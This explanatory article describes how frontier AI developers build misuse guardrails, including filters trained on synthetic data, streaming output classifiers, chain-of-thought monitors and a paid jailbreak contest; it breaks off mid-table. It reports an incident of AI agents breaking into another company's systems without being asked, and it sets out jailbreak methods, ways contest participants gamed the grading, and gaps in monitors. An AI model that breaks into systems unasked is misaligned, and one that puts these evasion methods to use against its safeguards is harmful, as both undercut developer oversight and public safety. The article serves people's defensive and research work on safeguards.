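# Misuse guardrails in frontier AI models: filters trained on synthetic data and chain-of-thought monitors

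## What are these guardrails, and what are they meant to stop?

Guardrails are safeguards that limit what people can get out of an AI model. The developers of the strongest language models, including Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT), train each model to decline dangerous requests. They also run separate systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. The strictest of these systems cover help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Developers use these systems because training alone doesn't stop people from finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

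Some of the separate systems are classifiers, programs that read text and score how likely it is to be harmful. Developers train them largely on synthetic data, examples generated by another model. Other systems are language models that reason about a conversation before classifying it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks about a laboratory procedure, and the model can also search the web and run code. The first guardrail is an input filter, a classifier that judges the prompt before or while the model answers. According to Anthropic's help pages, the checks on Claude Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. The developer chooses the threshold score above which the system blocks a request or escalates it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false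 positives, which are harmless requests that the guardrail stops. Every later classifier has a threshold with the same tradeoff.

If the prompt passes, the model begins working on it. Current models usually write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Refusal training takes effect at this stage. It requires no separate program, because the developer has trained the model itself to recognise and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but the model still failed to refuse about one attack in twelve, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

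An activation probe can check a model's internals while the model is generating text. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and a probe is a very small classifier that checks them for signs that harmful content is coming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system, which it calls "activation classifiers". When the probe finds those signs, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Engineers call this a cascade, in which all traffic gets a check that uses little computing and only suspicious cases get one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a cascade for guarding Claude, explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because each one leads to a further check, which takes some extra computing,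 instead of an immediate refusal.

The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, that updates its score at every token (a word or a piece of one). The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts off the answer once the score passes a threshold. If a user has set up a code with the model in the prompt, a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to catch such arrangements. An exchange classifier can also catch them, because it judges the answer together with the prompt.

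A guardrail can send a blocked request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

A model with tools can also run code, open pages or move files, and a check on its prose would miss most of that. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the chain of thought alongside the tool actions and the rest of the conversation, and can pause or end the session. The monitor runs in parallel with the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can therefore happen before the monitor steps in. OpenAI does not use the monitor in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

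The last stage comes after the conversation. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach set risk levels to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI also switches Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk, so a user's record affects which later requests Astra refuses. Anthropic likewise says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5.

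Nobody involved claims that any of these layers is sound by itself. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "swiss-cheese" analogy from accident research, in which every slice has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up.

### Reasoning monitors, chain-of-thought monitors and the harms they look for

A reasoning monitor is a language model that reasons through a case before giving a verdict. It is easily confused with a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning of the model it guards.

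A monitor can reason, read the reasoning of the model it monitors, or do both. The second tier of OpenAI's misuse monitoring is a "safety reasoner", a reasoning model trained to sort responses into threat categories and block the high-risk ones. OpenAI describes it as judging messages and responses, and doesn't mention it reading Astra's private reasoning. The monitor on Astra's tool use does read that reasoning, but OpenAI describes it as a system of classifiers, which need not reason themselves. OpenAI also had another reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read Astra's chains of thought to find out how often Astra thinks about being graded.

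The distinction matters because the systems are meant to detect different harms. Misuse is harm that a user asks for, while misalignment is harmful action that the model takes without anyone asking. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported a case of suspected misuse in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude, in the company's words, could support biological weapons development. The standard recent case of misalignment is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill but broke into another company's systems without any user requesting it.

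OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. Against malicious users, such as someone seeking a recipe for a poison, it relies mostly on refusal training, classifiers and offline detection. Against unauthorised actions, it relies first on alignment training and then on chain-of-thought monitoring. This monitoring depends on the model continuing to write down the reasoning that matters, a property called monitorability, and OpenAI found that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

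### Why one leaked answer worries developers less than a reusable method

Developers have mostly been concerned with novices who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon but lack the training. The worry is uplift, meaning what the model enables such a person to do that they could not have done without it. Sharma and colleagues set three conditions for significant uplift. The novice must be able to get accurate information reliably, since someone without expertise cannot check a scientific claim. The model must help with the vast majority of the novice's different questions. Its help must also be highly detailed, correct and specific, not just general knowledge.

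A universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field, can meet all three conditions, while a single leaked answer meets none of them very well. Sharma and colleagues write that such a jailbreak turns the model into a variant "without any safeguards". Studies differ on how many requests count as "most". In the paid contest that tested their first system, Sharma and colleagues asked for one method that would get answers to all ten questions on a fixed list.

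OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Astra card. It says it is less concerned about a single response slipping past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder the attacker along the way. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on real weapon-makers.

Results from that contest can illustrate the argument. The red teamers, people trying to break the safeguard in order to test it, competed for bounties of up to $15,000. The best of them got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, counting everything that person submitted. If we treat that as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process, and assume that every step needs one and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, then the chance of getting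 through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, which is roughly one attempt in 165.

This simplifies a model in the paper's Appendix C, which gives the attacker better odds. There, a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail still gives 50%. With classifiers, the attacker gets the first kind 60% of the time and the second kind 40% of the time, so the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. With a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse, the chance is 0.95 at every step.

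| Steps in the process | Only detailed answers count (0.60 a step) | Appendix C, with classifiers (0.77 a step) | Appendix C, helpful-only model (0.95 a step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 60% |
| 50 | under one in a billion | about 2 in a million | 7.7% |

If we use the averages, the guarded attacker is about 36,000 times behind the unguarded one at fifty steps. Sharma and colleagues drew random samples from their model and report a median reduction of 100,000-fold. The difference hardly matters, because the model is rough and they offer it only as an illustration. The pattern that carries over is that modest obstacles at each step multiply into a large one if there are enough steps.

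The 60% is the share of questions that one person got the model to answer, which isn't quite the chance of success per step. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, which matters because a real process fails at its hardest step. Counting answers with at least half the detail, only four of the submitted reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest.

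Real attackers can also ask again. If the chance of success were 0.6 on each attempt, a second independent attempt at every step would raise the chance of completing all ten steps from 0.6% to 17%, and a third would raise it to 52%. But retrying helps only if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice cannot do. Anthropic later ran a public demonstration in which an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the work, points out that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower.

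This calculation depends most on the assumption that the steps are independent, which a universal jailbreak breaks. If six of ten attackers have a method that works at every step and the other four have nothing, the average success rate at each step is still 60%. But the share who complete all ten steps is now also 60%, a hundred times the earlier figure, because anyone with the method passes every step. A method that works for one person can also be passed on to others.

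The industry has started to grade jailbreaks accordingly. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. A separate score for scope runs from zero, for a jailbreak that works on a single action or target, to three, for one that carries over to unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

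### Attackers who do not fit the model

The many-steps argument is weaker for attacks that take fewer steps. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with two scenarios, a mass-casualty explosive and an attack on the electrical grid. Despite refusals, removed content and suspended accounts, they got usable information from every platform in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and the agency judged the resulting plans largely viable. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and the agency agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Even so, the result is a reason not to extend an argument about fifty-step laboratory work to every kind of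 attack.

The argument is also harder to apply to cyber attacks, because a user can split an intrusion into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns. It prioritizes reusable jailbreaks here too, but also tracks one-off failures that would give an attacker a consequential step.

Experts are harder to guard against because they can recognise wrong answers, so they depend less on the model being reliable, and an expert stuck at one point may need only one answer. OpenAI's framework reserves its Critical level in biology for an expert pursuing a novel pathogen. OpenAI is preparing for that level but does not say Astra has reached it. Anthropic's reasons for strict filters on Fable 5 already include state weapons programmes and skilled actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary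 research.

The disguise works because much of biology is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The text alone gives a filter little evidence of the user's intent. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It has since narrowed the block by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the list of permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic generates the training examples.

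## How is synthetic data turned into a working filter?

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published the process that turns a constitution into a filter, but withheld some details for security. Their fullest example is a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, that screen only for help with chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues came to this method after trying simpler ones. In early experiments they trained a model to refuse attacks that had already worked, but the training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They also tried prompted classifiers, which are general-purpose models given written instructions about what to flag and need no training data. They built the new classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, which means training it further on one narrow task. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from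 instructions, let more jailbreaks through, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run than the fine-tuned classifiers, even when it reasoned before answering or had 32 worked examples in its prompt.

### Writing the two lists

The forbidden list starts from Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group of chemicals. It forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing any chemical in that group. It also forbids help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals.

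The permitted list is much longer. A large part of it is harmless chemistry, such as common medicines, cleaning products, cooking, batteries and high-school laboratory work. It also includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, and harmless subjects outside chemistry, like gardening and film reviews. The list even includes many harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as those about ransomware, fake IDs and insider trading. The classifier learns to let all of these through because its only purpose is to catch harmful requests about chemical weapons. Claude's refusal training and other safeguards handle the other harmful requests.

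Many of the permitted entries reuse the vocabulary of the forbidden ones:

| Forbidden, for controlled chemicals | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Scaling up production | Scaling up production of agriculture |
| Purification | Purification of natural gas |
| Ordering controlled chemicals | Ordering a product on Amazon |
| Data on how to access chemical laboratories | Accessing a college laboratory |
| Developing release systems for a weapon | Developing release systems for a computer program |
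| Evading export controls | Circumventing export controls for animals |

Sharma and colleagues don't explain the purpose of these pairs, which is probably to make the classifier consider the whole sentence. If "scaling up production" appeared only in harmful examples, the classifier could learn to react to the phrase and ignore what someone is producing.

### Generating and varying the examples

A helpful-only model writes the queries for every category, since an ordinary version of Claude would refuse to write many of them. The same model then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query. Because even a helpful-only model sometimes declines a request or wanders off topic, another model, working from a prompt, removes accidental refusals. If a refusal stayed in the data labeled "harmful answer", the output classifier would learn to treat polite refusals as dangerous content.

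At this point the data consists of fairly plain questions and answers, but attackers rarely ask plainly, so the next stage rewrites each example in ways that keep its meaning and therefore its label. Sharma and colleagues use translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and known styles of jailbreak, and they also combine these methods. If they used five languages, five paraphrases and five attack styles, one forbidden question could become 125 training examples, all labeled as forbidden.

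Automated red teaming adds attacks that are longer and less predictable. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and outlines an attack that may span several conversation turns. It then writes out each stage, and the pipeline tries the finished attack on a target system. Other models judge whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. The pipeline adds successful attacks to a pool and gives the attacking model examples from it for its next attempts.

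Sharma and colleagues found that training on every successful attack made the classifiers refuse too much. Many of these attacks had produced something harmful without answering the original question, which added noise to the training set. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each answer with one that a helpful-only model gave to the original question without the attack, and kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough. They then added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons, because otherwise the extra training examples on those subjects would all have been attacks.

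Attacks and innocent questions together made up less than 2% of the training data. They improved the classifiers that paid red teamers tested for Anthropic, but the team left them out of the chemistry classifiers' training data because in early experiments the innocent questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

The last ingredient is a pool of harmless text that doesn't come from the constitution, which Anthropic's summary of the work describes as a fixed set of benign queries from a contractor. Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for this pool.

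### Training the input filter

The input filter classifies a prompt by predicting the next token, as an ordinary language model does. A template wraps the user's whole prompt, describes the task and stops partway through a sentence about whether the conversation is harmful. The token the classifier predicts next is the verdict. Training raises the probability of the correct verdict. The system can then compare the probability of "harmful" with a threshold.

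Another common way to build a classifier is to add a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. Sharma and colleagues tried both designs and found that next-token prediction was more accurate, especially for the input filter. They suggest this is because the model was originally trained to predict the next token, so this design can use what it has already learned about language. A value head starts with untrained parameters, which may overfit, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Next-token prediction also benefits from the template's description of the task, which a value head doesn't have.

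The best starting point for the filter was a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to behave as an assistant. Versions trained to be harmless and versions trained only to be helpful both did worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because assistant training teaches a model other ideas of harm. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, for example, would have to unlearn this before it could apply a constitution that covers only chemical weapons.

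The input filter's rule against setting up codes with Claude applies regardless of what the coded message contains, so inventing a harmless code for a treasure hunt can trigger it.

### Training a filter that reads an unfinished answer

The output classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so each score is a forecast based on partial text. If the classifier waited until the answer was finished, the system would have to either show the user the full answer before checking it or withhold all of it until the check was done.

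Sharma and colleagues chose a value head for this classifier because it made streaming simpler to build, even though it was less accurate in their comparison. The value head can also reuse computations from earlier tokens, so the classifier doesn't need to reprocess the whole answer each time a token is added.

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For an answer of T tokens, with a label y that is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, the loss is:

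L = λ · L_NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here p₁ is the classifier's estimate, after one token, of the probability that the full answer is harmful, p₂ is its estimate after two tokens, and so on to the end. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong yes-or-no forecast. It equals −ln(p) when the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.11 if the forecast is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss adds up the penalty at every token, so recognising harm early lowers the total.

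The first term, L_NTP, is the ordinary next-token loss on the text of the answer, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is harmful. It regularises training by requiring the classifier to keep predicting text reasonably well while it learns to score it, which limits how far the model can move from what it already knew. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

Giving every token the label of the full answer causes a problem when a harmful answer begins harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Every token in the shared paragraph is labelled 1 in that answer and 0 in the other. As *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out, the standard loss then pushes the forecast towards 0.5 throughout the harmless paragraph. If one in ten such answers in the training set ended badly, the best forecast would be 0.1.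 The score for an ordinary opening therefore depends partly on how common harmful endings are in the training data. Data written to fit a list of forbidden categories will have far more of them than real traffic does.

A second problem comes from how the system uses the scores. Once a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer, and a low score on the next token can't undo that. The per-token loss doesn't reflect this, since it treats a brief spike as one mistake among hundreds. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, which replaces each score with the highest score so far. Take an answer of four tokens:

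| Token | Score for this token | Cumulative maximum | Halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the answer is harmless, the four penalties add up to 1.89 with the plain scores and 2.74 with the cumulative maximum, because the false alarm at the third token counts again at the fourth. The difference grows quickly with length. Answers in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 607 tokens, and a false alarm on the third token of such an answer would count 605 times. If the answer is harmful, the cumulative maximum instead lowers the total from 5.47 to 4.63, because a classifier that has already given a high score doesn't need to repeat it. Training on the cumulative maximum therefore favors a classifier that keeps its scores low until it is confident, and Sharma and colleagues found that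 it performed better.

The cumulative maximum is harder to train with. In the example, the penalty at the fourth token depends only on the score at the third, so the model learns nothing from its score at the fourth. Early in training, when the scores are close to arbitrary, the model would learn mostly from whichever token happened to score highest. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the target gradually. Training begins with the plain scores and blends in more of the cumulative maximum until, three-quarters of the way through, it uses only the cumulative maximum.

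This doesn't solve the problem of shared openings, because a harmless first paragraph is still labeled harmful when the full answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later trained its activation probes with a different loss, which gives very little weight to tokens the probe scores as harmless. This loss outperformed both the cumulative maximum and the gradual blend.

A filter that stops an answer partway may act too late to keep harmful content from the user. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier alone had caught an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with an unguarded model's answer. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have seen harmful content. That is a low rate for a text classifier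 that works one token at a time, though the language model making the comparison could have missed some cases.

### Setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues decided first how many false positives they would accept and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two chemistry classifiers. The combination they wanted had to satisfy three conditions:

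- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
- On single-question WildChat conversations, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, the rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The thresholds strongly affect how often a filter refuses requests. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while the chemistry classifiers raised refusals on that traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The thresholds don't account for the whole difference, because the constitution and other things also changed. Still, the number of attacks a filter stops means little without the false positive rate at the same thresholds.

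Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds using their own set of jailbreak attempts, which probably makes the results on those attempts look slightly better than they should. They had only two numbers to choose, so there wasn't much room to overfit. The choice of harmless conversations may matter more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set several later systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and in their first week on Anthropic's real traffic those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. Users therefore saw fewer refusals than the WildChat rate, but a lower threshold would have caught more attacks and still kept refusals on real traffic within 0.1%.

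### Why the permitted list makes the filter stronger

Training on examples from the permitted list helps a classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false positives. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without these examples, keeping the contractor's pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness, the ability to catch attacks, by over 40%.

Learning what is permitted also helps a classifier catch attacks, because it lets the developer lower the threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier hasn't learned that questions about cleaning products are fine, and scores them at 0.8. To stay within the limit on false positives, the developer has to put the threshold above 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.75 gets through. If the classifier learns from the permitted list to score those questions at 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5, and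 the filter catches the same attack without having learned anything new about attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also removed each part of the permitted list in turn. Each removal made both classifiers perform worse, particularly the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both. So even examples as far from chemical weapons as ransomware and gardening were useful. A classifier needs to learn what falls outside its subject, and these classifiers evidently didn't learn that well enough from the contractor's general pool alone.

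A developer can maintain a filter by finding out which harmless subjects the current version blocks too often, adding them to the permitted list, generating new examples and training again. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that this loop reduced false positives. Anthropic later used much the same method to narrow the biology block on Fable 5.

### What happens with more data and larger models

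Synthetic data costs less than text that people write and label, so it is useful to know whether adding more keeps improving the classifier. Sharma and colleagues separately varied the classifier's size, the amount of data and the number of ways of rewriting it. In each experiment, they held false positives at a fixed limit and measured the share of attacks the classifier caught.

To test the effect of size, researchers trained classifiers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of data. Larger classifiers consistently caught more. Larger input filters also had a smaller performance gap between attack styles they had seen in training and styles they hadn't. This second result is more useful because attackers will look for styles the filter hasn't seen.

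Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on progressively larger portions of the training set produced substantial gains. Adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped too, but that experiment used only a quarter of the data, so it doesn't show how much extra variety would help a classifier trained on the full set.

Surprisingly, the output classifiers did better on attacks with unfamiliar techniques than on those with familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The unfamiliar techniques changed the prompts, which the output classifiers don't process, so the answers may not have been unfamiliar. The unfamiliar attacks were also more likely to damage the guarded model's ability to answer sensibly, and garbled answers may look more suspicious. The result is therefore weak evidence that output classifiers work well on unfamiliar material.

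More data doesn't help every kind of classifier. When Anthropic trained a much smaller activation probe on similar synthetic data for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, about a quarter of the set worked as well as all of it.

### What a written list can miss

Every example in the pipeline comes from something a person or a model thought of in advance, so the data has gaps in its coverage of what ordinary users do and what attackers will try next.

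For ordinary users, the gap shows up in harder chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, and show that larger classifiers generally flag fewer of these questions when the share of attacks caught stays the same. The permitted list may also contribute. It leans heavily towards household, industrial and school chemistry, and a classifier that has seen mostly simple chemistry labelled "harmless" could come to treat difficulty itself as a warning sign. The experiment with larger classifiers doesn't rule this out, since a more capable model might also generalise better from an incomplete list.

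Real conversations are also much longer than short questions about a topic. The inputs in the Claude.ai sample averaged more than 19,000 tokens, the length of a substantial report, because people paste in documents and carry on long exchanges. Sharma and colleagues recommend including real traffic in the tests, and measured refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Such tests can show that a filter blocks too much. But the classifier is not trained on those conversations, so the developer has to work out what went wrong and describe it in the constitution.

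To test the filter against unfamiliar attacks, the paper's team set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them. The techniques came from published research, Anthropic's internal red teaming and various text transformations, so they were new to the classifier but people in the field had already thought of them. Later testing found two broad types of attack that still got past filters of this design. Both exploited the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. More training examples might have helped, but Anthropic fixed the problem mainly by letting one classifier see both.

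*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that synthetic tests are useful for quick improvement, but that relying on them alone can lead to overfitting to a limited set of cases. It recommends regular red teaming by people. The synthetic pipeline is better for responding to the attacks they find than for anticipating new ones. Sharma and colleagues could respond to a weakness quickly by changing the instructions and generating new data, without collecting examples by hand.

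Anthropic has acknowledged some of these gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* proposes, among other improvements, training data that better represents what real users send and synthetic examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, adds that automated red teaming could help generate better training data. These last two ideas are close to what the team had dropped from the chemistry classifiers a year earlier, when innocent questions near the boundary made the data noisier. The two positions are compatible if the problem was incorrect labels. Examples near the boundary are the most informative when labeled correctly, but a model that writes examples in bulk will mislabel some, and those errors do the most damage.

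### What other developers disclose

xAI, the maker of Grok, has described a different mixture. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trains its input filters on "a mix of synthetic and production data" and has Grok apply different attacks to that data systematically. The filters cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Production data should help with the first of the two gaps, because the filter learns from what users really type. It will help less with weapons, since real attempts to build one are presumably rare in anyone's traffic, and that may be why xAI still needs synthetic examples.

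xAI also reported how often its filter missed requests for restricted knowledge, using its own set of single questions:

| Subject | Missed when asked directly | Missed with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

Prompt injection here means adding text intended to manipulate the system. It made the filter miss far more harmful requests, although Grok's own refusal training may stop some of them. The figures can't show whether using production data produces a better filter than Anthropic's approach. xAI gave no false-positive rate for the filter, and developers can tune a filter to any miss rate if they let it block enough harmless requests. The two companies also used different questions and attacks.

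xAI's later cards give less detail about how its filters are trained. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, uses almost the same phrase about synthetic and production data, but now to describe training the model to refuse. It still mentions input filters for chemical and biological knowledge and states that they refuse almost all direct requests, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the filters' training data. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, states that the model "may be augmented" with input and topical filters, and again doesn't describe their training data. It mentions synthetic dangerous and benign queries only as part of a test, in which Grok 4.5 with all its safeguards on correctly refused 97.9% of the dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of the dangerous chemistry queries. Those results combine the model's refusals with the filters', so they don't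 show how much the filters contribute. The missing description of training data doesn't mean that xAI has changed its method.

OpenAI used synthetic data for filters before Anthropic did. Sharma and colleagues cite *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov and colleagues, 2023), which describes using such data to train a general moderation service. Markov and colleagues also stressed data quality and active learning, in which the developer picks out the examples that would teach the classifier most and has those labelled next. For biology, the first tier of OpenAI's more recent system only has to decide whether a conversation is about biology. That is probably easier to teach than the distinction between permitted and forbidden chemistry, and the reasoning model in the second tier makes the harder judgement.

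## How did the first filters hold up against people paid to break them?

In summer 2024 Anthropic announced a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to find faults, for its first constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 that no participant had found a universal jailbreak. But the filters in that contest refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and people later broke filters of the same design that refused far less traffic.

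### The contest

Anthropic ran the contest through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. It invited 405 people from 800 applications, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. They included professors, contractors who test language models, and newcomers. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times.

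Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input filter and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from the same model. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report paid up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its method got the model to answer. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the contest, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

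The usual figure for the effort, "over 3,000 hours", is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into equal time slots and counted every slot in which a participant sent a query. They chose the slot length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If those participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

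Participants tried long conversations that escalated gradually, role-play, encodings, text hidden in images and tasks split into innocent-looking parts. They submitted 113 reports, of which Anthropic excluded 28, mostly because they didn't apply or covered the wrong subject. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give, but nine contained such answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same level of detail as a helpful-only model, no report answered more than five.

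### How participants beat the grading

Sharma and colleagues used rubric grading to decide whether an answer had half the detail. A helpful-only model first answered each question several times. They turned those answers into a rubric, a checklist of the facts and terms a useful answer would probably contain. A language model then gave each submitted answer a point for every item it covered, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least half the average score of the helpful-only model's answers. On one rubric with twelve items, five points were enough.

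A checklist like this measures how much an answer overlaps with a harmful one, not whether anyone could use it to do harm. The most successful participants exploited this difference in two ways. Some replaced the harmful question with a harmless one on a related subject, since the two answers would share much of their technical vocabulary. Others got the model to write at great length, so that the answer covered more of the checklist. One answer scored eight out of twelve without mentioning the dangerous substance. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent explicit and work on models without classifiers.

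Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of their system was the grading, and that many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. This is plausible, and it would mean that the filters did better than the raw results show. However, the conclusion depends on Anthropic's own reading of the answers, and on who is asking. An expert might know how to apply a general answer about a related subject, whereas a novice may not. Rubric grading can also miss a useful answer that uses unexpected terms.

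Answers needed only half the detail to qualify for payment, so participants had little reason to work towards complete ones. This is another reason for caution about the finding that no report got full detail on more than five questions. It is weaker evidence for the filters than the finding that no report got half the detail on all ten.

### What the 44% refusal rate means for the result

The contest's filters blocked too much harmless text for use in a commercial chatbot, and this overblocking made it harder to disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. The contest showed that filters trained on synthetic data can withstand a lot of skilled effort to break them if the developer is willing to refuse that many harmless requests. It couldn't show whether filters that users would tolerate can do the same.

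Sharma and colleagues partly addressed that question by training improved classifiers on the same constitution, starting from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. These refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, and fewer of the contest's recorded attacks succeeded against them than against the original filters. But participants had developed those attacks by probing the original filters and had no chance to look for weaknesses in the new ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may therefore not be representative.

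### The flaw outside the classifier

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after each flag, about a fifth of an average Claude.ai answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute the report's success to this error and don't count it against the classifiers.

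That is the right way to score a classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed. Running the classifier on stored answers would not have revealed the problem, because the test would have counted all those answers as caught. The estimate that only 1.17% of attempts leaked harmful text before the cutoff has the same limitation, because it assumes a live system stops exactly where the score crosses the threshold. Sharma and colleagues recommend red teaming the deployment as well as the classifiers.

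### How much each layer added

To compare the layers, Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the contest prompts on versions of Claude with different safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
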